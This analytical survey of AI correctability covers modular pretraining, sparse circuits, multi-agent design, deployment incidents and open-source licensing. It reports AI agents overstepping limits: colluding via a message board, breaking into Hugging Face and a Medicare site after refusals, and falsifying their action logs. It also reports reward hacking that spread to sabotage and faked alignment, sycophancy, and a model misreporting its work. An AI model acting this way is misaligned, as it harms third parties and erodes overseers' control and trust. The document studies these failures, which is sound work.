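Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to larger models and more subjects. They gave each layer a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. For example, the developer might give a hospital the version with virology and the public the version with no modules.

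The researchers express performance as the share of ordinary training needed to reach it. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Much of what a model learns early on about any subject is general language, so the score can be this high even for a subject the developers have removed.

When every document had a label, the method performed about as well as training a separate model without each subject, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training. When half the documents had no label, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 in a model with 800 million parameters, compared with 0.85 when the labelled documents were left out instead. Removal also became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind at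 the two largest sizes, and one of the scores at 5 billion did not fit the trend.

Their relearning test was fairly mild, using about half a million tokens. They expect a determined attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge, as would happen if the attacker trained a model that had never seen it. They don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also warn that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap heavily, such as making vaccines and making biological weapons.

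In all these experiments, the researchers removed something they could identify in the training data. A developer can collect papers about virology, but it is much harder to collect the documents that teach a model to deceive people, since novels, news reports and histories may all contribute. A wrong goal could also come from the rewards in post-training rather than from any particular document. Absorption might help if developers had some reliable examples of the fault, because similar cases might then change the same weights. But none of the experiments involved removing a goal, so they are better evidence for removing dangerous knowledge than for correcting misalignment.

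### Circuits small enough to read

To correct a fault they cannot label in advance, developers need a way to find it inside the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make this easier by training models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

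The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of units and connections that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark it opened with, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that second signal determines which mark the model writes.

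To check such a circuit, the researchers froze everything outside it at its average activity, and the model could still do the task. When they froze the circuit instead, performance collapsed.

Gao and colleagues found a fault in another circuit, which decides how to close a list. The model must write one closing bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model write one bracket where it needed two. The model failed on long lists as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

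Much like a mechanic, the researchers found the faulty mechanism by inspection and predicted when it would fail. Repairing it could still be difficult, because the circuit's parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network and a change that improves bracket counting might affect other behaviour.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial share of the surviving weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

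The researchers suggest using small sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal signals and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where the text called for a double one.

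| Method | Largest model | What developers can separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of experts per document | 14 billion parameters | Groups of experts for different subjects | Up to 2 points lower on four of five sets of tests |
| Experts trained on separate data | 37 billion parameters | The influence of each collection | 2.5 times the computation per token, in a version with three experts |
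| Weights reserved for one subject | 254 million parameters | Biology | 5% to 6% of training computation |
| Modules that developers can switch off | 5 billion parameters | Four subjects | At most 10% more active weights in the layers with modules |
| Mostly zero weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | The steps of simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

Separating a whole subject within a model takes little compute, but it gives developers only coarse control. The only method that lets people follow individual steps takes far too much compute for a leading model.

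### Separate agents with the same weights

Developers can also leave the network whole and divide the system around it. Suppose a company handles invoices with four AI agents, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions. A reader extracts each invoice's details, a planner decides what the company owes, a checker looks for fraud, and a payer sends the money. Engineers can rewrite one agent's instructions or remove one of its tools without retraining anything.

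Permissions limit the damage a faulty model can do. If a forged invoice contains a hidden instruction to empty the company's account, the part that reads invoices may try to follow it, but ordinary software allows only the part that makes payments to access the bank.

The reader can still pass the forged details on to the others. If all four agents run on the same model weights, a trick that works on one may well work on the next. Suppose each agent misses one forgery in 100. If their mistakes were independent, one forgery in 10,000 would get past both the reader and the checker. But if the checker misses half of the forgeries that fool the reader, one in 200 gets past both.

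Different instructions may reduce this overlap, because a model told to look for fraud may detect what it missed while copying figures. The company can measure the overlap by giving both agents the same forgeries. It can also run the checker on another developer's model, which may share fewer of the reader's weaknesses.

Shared weights also mean that a repair can affect every agent. If the developer retrains the model to recognise a new kind of forgery, all four agents improve. But the retraining may also alter how the planner calculates what the company owes, so engineers have to test every role again. With four separate models, they could keep most of their earlier test results.

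Removable modules offer a compromise. Roland and colleagues cite the security principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should have only the permissions it needs. A company could apply this to knowledge as well as tools, for example by running the invoice reader without the cybersecurity module. All the agents would still share any fault in the core.

### Would a hand-built design be easier to correct?

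Some researchers want to avoid opaque networks by writing the algorithms of intelligence by hand. A programmer can read a sorting program and see that it returns the same items it received. If an AI consisted of many such pieces, people might understand each piece and then the whole. The AI's methods of learning and planning would stay fixed, and only its model of the world would change as it learned. Supporters hope that people who understood these methods could make the AI build a readable world model, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

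Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that readable algorithms do not produce readable knowledge. An AI needs an enormous number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black. People would probably never finish typing them all in, and a learning algorithm that found them would fill the world model with unlabelled entries, each recording something like "pattern 24,953 makes pattern 217,364 slightly more likely". OpenCog's network of concepts would have the same problem once it had learned enough on its own. Byrnes adds that current AI already combines a readable training procedure, such as Karpathy's 200 lines of code, with unreadable weights.

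Supporters of hand-built systems reply that the form of the knowledge matters. For example, a trained network may do clock arithmetic by a roundabout method based on waves, while a programmer can write the same calculation in one short line. Byrnes answers that arithmetic is a poor guide because it requires no learned facts about the world. For image recognition, he compares a network of 100 million weights with 5 million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. He expects the Python to be only slightly easier to understand.

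The sparse models give some support to both sides. Gao and colleagues could explain their circuits completely, but each one took a researcher about a day. If a capable model contained a million such circuits, explaining them all would take one researcher about 4,500 years, at 220 working days a year. AI could do much of the labelling, as it did for Herbst and colleagues, but people would then have to trust the labels.

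Byrnes's objection is therefore strong against the hope that people could read an entire advanced AI, but weaker against reading one part for a particular purpose. Gao and colleagues, for example, discovered why their model would miscount brackets without needing to understand the whole model.

He also doubts that a readable design would settle the hardest safety questions. The designers of a hand-written planner could limit how many steps ahead it looks, but they would not know how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and the dangerous plan might be shorter than the one they wanted. The AI would also learn how to influence people, and its designers would still have to search the unlabelled entries for the difference between advising someone and manipulating them.

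## Are faults in deployed AI systems found and repaired in time?

If developers cannot find a model's goals in its weights, they have to learn about its faults from its behaviour. Several serious faults came to light in 2025 and 2026, so we can now check how well this works. For each fault, it matters how people found it, how long that took, what harm it did in the meantime, and whether the repair held.

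### Faults that researchers chose

Researchers who plant a fault in a model can tell whether others have found it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. Four teams that did not know about this objective then searched the model for anything worrying. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed. An outside auditor without this access may therefore miss a fault that the developer could find.

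Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), describes how one fault led to others. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program's tests pass without writing a program that works. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks succeeded. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to attempt sabotage and to fake agreement with its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do either.

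Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Developers who had tested only conversations would have thought the training had worked. Three remedies were more effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. With the last remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage.

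In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could repair ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five sets of tests, and tried again.

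The score for each set of tests was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% therefore closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so an agent could not succeed by repairing the fault in one kind of test and ignoring another. With three sets of tests, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53%. A method that closes 40% of each gap scores 40%.

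The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. When agents had only one set of tests to improve on, the repair did not carry over to other tests. Most repairs were probably far from complete. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

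Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents, unlike the researchers, could revise a method after seeing its score. Their score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Five agents cost about $4 an hour each, or $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computers that trained the small model. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

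In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired a version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so this is modest evidence that an AI can help correct a stronger successor. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the repaired model's score on that same audit.

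Chen and colleagues chose ten faults beforehand, each already named and with tests built for it, so they did not study how people discover a fault or what it does until then. The hidden-objective experiment did test discovery, but its teams knew they were in an exercise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults have no tests for an agent to improve on, and that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. They suggest training a model to forecast the faults of each generation of AI from those of earlier ones. They also did not test whether their repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

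A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, but nobody can count the cheating it missed. In most of the detected cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could go wrong even if no agent cheats, because people and agents may overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that the next model is safe.

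### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had made it agree with users too readily. None of the company's release tests measured this fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday, its own monitoring and users' comments had made the model's sycophancy clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how one user tested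 ChatGPT by pretending to have an eating disorder and asking for encouragement, and ChatGPT replied with slogans praising hunger.

The fault came from how several changes interacted, as with the 80 modules that each pass their own tests. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

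Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but its scores were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI trusted the scores and later called this the wrong decision. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the users in the trial were rewarding the faulty behaviour.

OpenAI could cleanly remove the update by restoring the old version because ChatGPT ran on the company's own servers. But the rollback did not solve the problem of how to train on users' approval without encouraging flattery. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its scores were good.

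### Eight weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack was understood

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolated test environments to contain them.

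The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a file | No response reported |
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
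| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and found login details for Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the attack |
| 16 July | Were still working against OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI stopped the tests, traced the attack to its agents and announced this |

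OpenAI understood what its agents had done about eight weeks after staff first noticed the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. The alert of 27 June was probably the best opportunity to act. Two weeks before the attack, the staff who investigated the alert had linked the activity to agents using an improvised message board. But the people who led the repairs in July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

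Those repairs held for about two days. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and withdrew the agents' login details, and rebuilding the service wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had found other weaknesses and started a new board. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that forbidden communication between agents had become more common as that training went on. The habit was probably still in the model's weights after engineers repaired the service.

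Training, which developers rely on to correct a model, had also strengthened the agents' tendency to cheat. In one exercise, an agent gained access to a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Yudkowsky had warned against responding to an alarm by fixing the visible problem and carrying on, and the two-day repair resembles that response.

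Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and told the police before it knew who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led the company to the agents.

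The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. OpenAI then shut down the research model and related models and locked away their weights, but it did not find and shut down the last version until 29 July. Even a developer that holds every copy of a model may need more than a week to withdraw it completely.

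### How the agents overcame their separation

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone on its own task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. They had already worked out the answers the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never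 switched on the check they were trying to defeat, so their efforts could not have improved their scores.

The agents used the board to divide this work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that started with it. Others risked failing their own tasks to run an experiment for the rest. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

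A simple calculation shows what their separation should have achieved. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way past some barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

whether or not the agents can communicate. If they are truly separate, one or two agents get past the barrier on average. If they share what they learn, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 do. Separation does little to prevent the first success, but it limits how far that success spreads, and in July the agents had removed this limit before they reached Hugging Face.

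These agents met the conditions under which Drexler expects collusion to be easy, since most of them ran on the same model, had the same goal and could leave messages for one another. The incident is therefore little evidence for or against his proposal for judges with different training and opposing objectives. It is evidence against assuming that agents are independent just because they have separate instructions. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation arose because it had trained agents to work together, and they continued to do so on tasks where this was forbidden.

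Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that left after calling the activity on the board clearly unethical, and others that objected to particular tactics. But another agent hesitated to act against a real company, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to. The fellow agent had no authority to give permission, and the hesitant agent did not check whether it did. If a system depends on agents to restrain one another, they need to be able to tell a fellow agent's request from an instruction by the people in charge.

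METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Every case it found was a small test, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they hoped to fool the scorer, not people, but investigators depend on the same records. METR warns that it could have missed more skilful changes, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

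### An intrusion that nobody noticed

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search for similar behaviour elsewhere, and it found an intrusion from three weeks earlier. In June 2026, one of its internal agents, researching public spending on medicine, gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The site had refused some of the agent's requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

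Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion when it happened, early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents that the government presented to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible another 29 days later, on 10 September.

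The delays continued in Australia. The email arrived in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff read it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had detected nothing.

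The harm seems to have been small. The agent read some program files and settings, saw a list of file names and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the email came 83 days after the intrusion, and the delay would have been just as long if the files had been more sensitive.

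Australia responded by asking for the data to be moved to a newer, better protected website. That may protect these statistics, but it does not fix an agent that tries to get around refusals. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other incidents that OpenAI has acknowledged, including attempts on two US government websites and more than 50 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites. If OpenAI had detected the Medicare intrusion when it happened, it would have had about three weeks to respond before the attack on Hugging Face.

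### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because of internal test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

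According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model could nonetheless complete more complex tasks than its predecessor and was less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said that it was hard to make a model persist through obstacles and also stay within its permitted limits. For example, if a user asks an agent to book a flight and the airline's website rejects the payment, the agent may give up at once, or it may use a different card that the user never mentioned. Training that corrects the first fault can encourage the second, so developers have to test for both whenever they try to fix either.

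Of the four cases, this one has the best timing, since the tests came before the release and OpenAI acted on them. It is too early to judge the repair. OpenAI still has to find the cause, and it plans to keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour. If the cause lies in the base model, or in the way OpenAI rewards persistence, the fault may return in a later version.

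### Did correction work?

| Case | How people found the fault | How long it took | Harm before then | Whether the repair held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' comments and OpenAI's monitoring | About 3 days | Flattery and some dangerous encouragement | Yes, for that update |
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later traced its source | 8 weeks after staff first noticed the behaviour | Access to servers, private code and some internal data | The repairs of early July failed within days |
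| Medicare website | A review that followed the Hugging Face attack | 54 days, and 29 more to tell Australia | Unauthorised access to files, with no patient records found | Agents got past another barrier in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Before release | None reported among customers | Not yet known |

Someone who favours correction can point out that people found all these faults and that none caused a disaster. OpenAI withdrew one model within days, locked away another and gave up a valuable release. It also had better tools for detecting the Hugging Face attack than the ones it used. Its safety monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before acting), were not running on the tests in July. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke in. It also found that the model was over 100 times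 less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software. On this view, OpenAI knew how to prevent the attack but had not applied this knowledge to its own research.

The one-day figure is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors by studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. The monitors also depend on agents writing down what they intend to do. The agents in July did so openly, even while planning to falsify other records. In 2013 Amodei called the transparency of an AI's workings the linchpin of the debate, and these notes are a form of transparency that hardly anyone expected then. But nobody designed a model's notes to be a faithful record of its goals, and a later model might leave its plans out of them.

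Supporters of prior design can also argue that the harm was limited mainly because the agents' goal was to pass a test. The agents had several days inside another company's systems and longer inside OpenAI's, and agents with more dangerous goals could have used that time to copy themselves or destroy data. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Engadget quotes OpenAI as writing that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

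How quickly a fault is found seems to depend on who it affects. Millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery and could complain about it, and OpenAI's testers were looking for the kinds of fault they found in GPT-6.1 Astra. In June and July the agents worked where no user could see them, and the organisations they harmed did not know whose agents they were. AI companies now do much of their work with such agents, so faults that few people see may also have the most opportunity to do harm.

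Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the company has repaired the causes. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to check whether such remedies reliably address the root causes, a process that could take weeks or months for a single incident.

OpenAI's new rules address the mistake of 27 June. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been quick enough in July, because the agents took about three days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face. In September another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it had reached a public chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the training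 run and paused similar work on its most capable models while it investigated.

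## What do publication and licences change?

OpenAI could lock away its research model after the attack on Hugging Face because the company held every copy, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has fixed the causes. Once a system is published, outsiders can examine it, but it can't be taken back. How far this is true depends on what the developer publishes, which may be the ideas alone, the code, the weights, the training data or all of them.

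### The case for open development

Goertzel and Pitt leaned towards open development partly because they distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if they are "genuine saints". Outsiders could seize a secret project by force, its leaders could become corrupt, or a member could defect after a quarrel. Goertzel and Pitt also expected an open project to contain fewer mistakes, quoting the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They added that secrecy prevents outside theorists from finding flaws in the design as well as the code.

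They did not claim to have a rigorous argument. They accepted that terrorists might copy an open project to make something destructive, but noted that terrorist groups made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public. They thought this was probably because few people in such groups could turn published research into working technology. This is less reassuring about finished models, because someone who downloads the weights does not need to build the model, and a capable model can supply some of the missing skill.

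Hibbard made a more political argument in *Open Source AI*. He wrote that the people who design and pay for a superhuman AI represent all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and will be strongly tempted to serve themselves instead. Societies limit corruption by making such people's decisions visible, so he wanted the design to be public. He rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets because nuclear weapons can only destroy, which gives the elites who control them reasons not to use them, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would grow stronger.

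Hibbard also thought openness would help the design-first camp. Mathematical proofs often contain errors that other people find after publication, and a large community could check whether a program meets the conditions of its proof. Later work on verified software supports him. Fonseca and colleagues found the missing rule in IronFleet's specification by changing the code and running the proof again, which they could not have done if the code had been secret.

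To counter misuse, he argued that benign and competent people should build AI before malicious or incompetent people do, and that their AIs should then stop the harmful ones. This plan relies on gradual progress, which he expected, and on defence being at least as easy as attack, which he did not show. His evidence that openness brings out the best in people was his experience with his own visualisation software, which he had published since 1989 without the trouble he feared. He called this evidence anecdotal, and graphics software is also of very little use to a malicious user.

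Goertzel has kept to his view in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 appeal for partners in a new AGI organisation. He writes that nobody should trust any one party, himself included, with the first human-level AI. He adds that governments and regulated industries will hesitate to depend on a system they can't audit and that a single board decision could redirect.

### Would thieves get the code anyway?

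In 2012, a $15 million investment in the AI company Vicarious prompted a forum discussion called *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. Its opening post imagined thirty times as much money going into similar projects over the next ten years, without strong incentives for safety. One participant proposed that volunteers build an open-source AGI first, arguing that a free and thoroughly tested system would leave companies with little to sell. The participant answered the objection that bad people would make their own versions by arguing that pirates crack commercial software within days and would probably steal an AGI's code the day after its release. The participant therefore thought the best protection would be for every programmer to have an editable copy of a friendly AGI.

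A critic asked the others to imagine a program, small enough for a floppy disk, that turns any laptop into a nuclear bomb. The critic would not want to give everyone a copy just because somebody was going to steal it, and suggested that a working AGI might likewise be a very cheap weapon but much less useful for defence. The proposer answered that this was why everyone should have one, because citizens, governments and criminals would then hold one another in check, as nuclear powers do.

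Nuclear deterrence works between a few states that know who would attack them and fear retaliation. It's much less likely to work on an anonymous person or on someone who doesn't mind dying. The argument from theft is also incomplete, because publishing the code gives it to everyone rather than to one thief who keeps it private.

Both sides are really arguing about what happens as the number of owners grows. Suppose that each person who studies a published system has a 1% chance of noticing a certain fault. If 300 people study it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

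1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Now suppose that each person who obtains the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it to do serious harm. If 3,000 people obtain it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Publication makes it more likely both that reviewers will find a program's flaws and that someone malicious will get a copy. If serious harm means a wave of spam, the extra reviewers are probably worth the risk. If it means the program on the floppy disk, one malicious owner is enough to cause the harm, and reviewers can't help because the program is doing what its user wants.

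### What each type of licence permits

Copyright normally stops people from copying or changing someone else's code without permission. A release licence gives that permission on certain conditions.

| Type | What users may do | Main conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Use, change and sell the work, and keep their changes private | Keep the licence text and copyright notices | MIT, Apache 2.0 |
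| Copyleft | Use, change and sell the work | Release distributed changes under the same licence, with source code | GPL, AGPL |
| Use-restricted | Use and change the work for permitted purposes | Obey the list of forbidden uses and pass it on | RAIL licences, Meta's Llama licences |

A company that improves a GPL program and runs it only on its own servers can keep its improvements secret, because it never distributes the program. Under the AGPL, it must offer the source code to people who use the modified program over a network. OpenCog's original framework uses the AGPL, so a company that offered an improved version as an online service would have to share its repairs with users. Under a permissive licence, the company could repair a dangerous fault in its own copy without disclosing the repair.

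Use-restricted licences are meant to control what people do with a system. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of an image generator whose RAIL ("Responsible AI License") forbids using it for medical advice. Companies also write their own licences, such as Meta's for Llama, which according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield* restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users, and use for some purposes and in some places. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that such licences are increasingly customised, so a business has to read each one.

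The Thousand Brains Project, which is building a learning system called Monty based on principles of the brain, chose the MIT licence. A patent can cover a method, so a user with permission to copy the code might still face a patent claim. Numenta, whose research Monty builds on, has pledged not to assert its patents on that work. It plans to keep patenting new findings so that it can defend the project against legal attacks.

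Viviane Clay explains the choice to open-source Monty in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, on the project's forum. She thinks it unrealistic to expect one well-meaning organisation to keep control of a powerful technology, and would rather let everyone study the risks and develop defences. The project publishes its code, training data and research meetings. One forum member replied that people had made the same case for face recognition and voice-cloning software, which then mostly served the richest organisations or gave criminals new tools. Robots might make this worse, since anyone can copy Monty's code but few people own a factory. Clay agreed that many applications would need hardware that not everyone can access, but said there was still time to adapt because Monty's abilities were limited.

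### How open are "open" models?

People often call a model open when they can download only its weights. To make the term clearer, the G7 (2026) group of large democracies proposed four labels:

- *Open source AI with open data* includes the weights, the code for training and running the model, and all the training data, under an open-source licence.
- *Open source AI* may leave out data that the developer cannot legally or technically share, but must describe it in detail.
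- *Open weights AI* includes the weights and the code for running the model, under an open-source licence.
- *Weights available AI* includes the same parts, under a licence that restricts their use.

RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied these labels to 68 models in 2026. Of these, 28 were closed, 20 were open weights and 20 were weights available. None qualified for either open-source label. RedMonk left out models with public data and training code, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, because they were less competitive.

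This limits what Goertzel and Pitt's many reviewers can do. Reviewers who have only a model's weights can test the model, search it for circuits and retrain it, but they can't look up the training examples that caused a fault, whereas they could read a faulty line in source code. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are strong arguments for treating training data as AI's equivalent of source code. By that standard, outsiders can't see the source of any model in RedMonk's survey.

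### What a licence cannot control

Copyright protects the code that expresses an algorithm but not the algorithm itself. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* quotes the US law, which excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". Anyone may therefore read Karpathy's 200 lines, learn how a GPT works and write a new program that does the same thing, whatever licence he chose.

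Designers who publish a safe core algorithm on condition that people keep its safeguards would have serious trouble enforcing that condition. A careless company could write its own version without the safeguards and not infringe copyright. A patent might give the designers a claim, but only for a limited time and in countries that had granted it, and they would have to publish the method to get one.

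The legal status of weights is less certain. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't cover them, because an automated process creates them and they work like a set of instructions. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* considers the argument that people author the weights because they control training at a high level, but finds it harder to answer the objection that weights are purely functional. If copyright doesn't apply, a copyleft licence on weights has little force.

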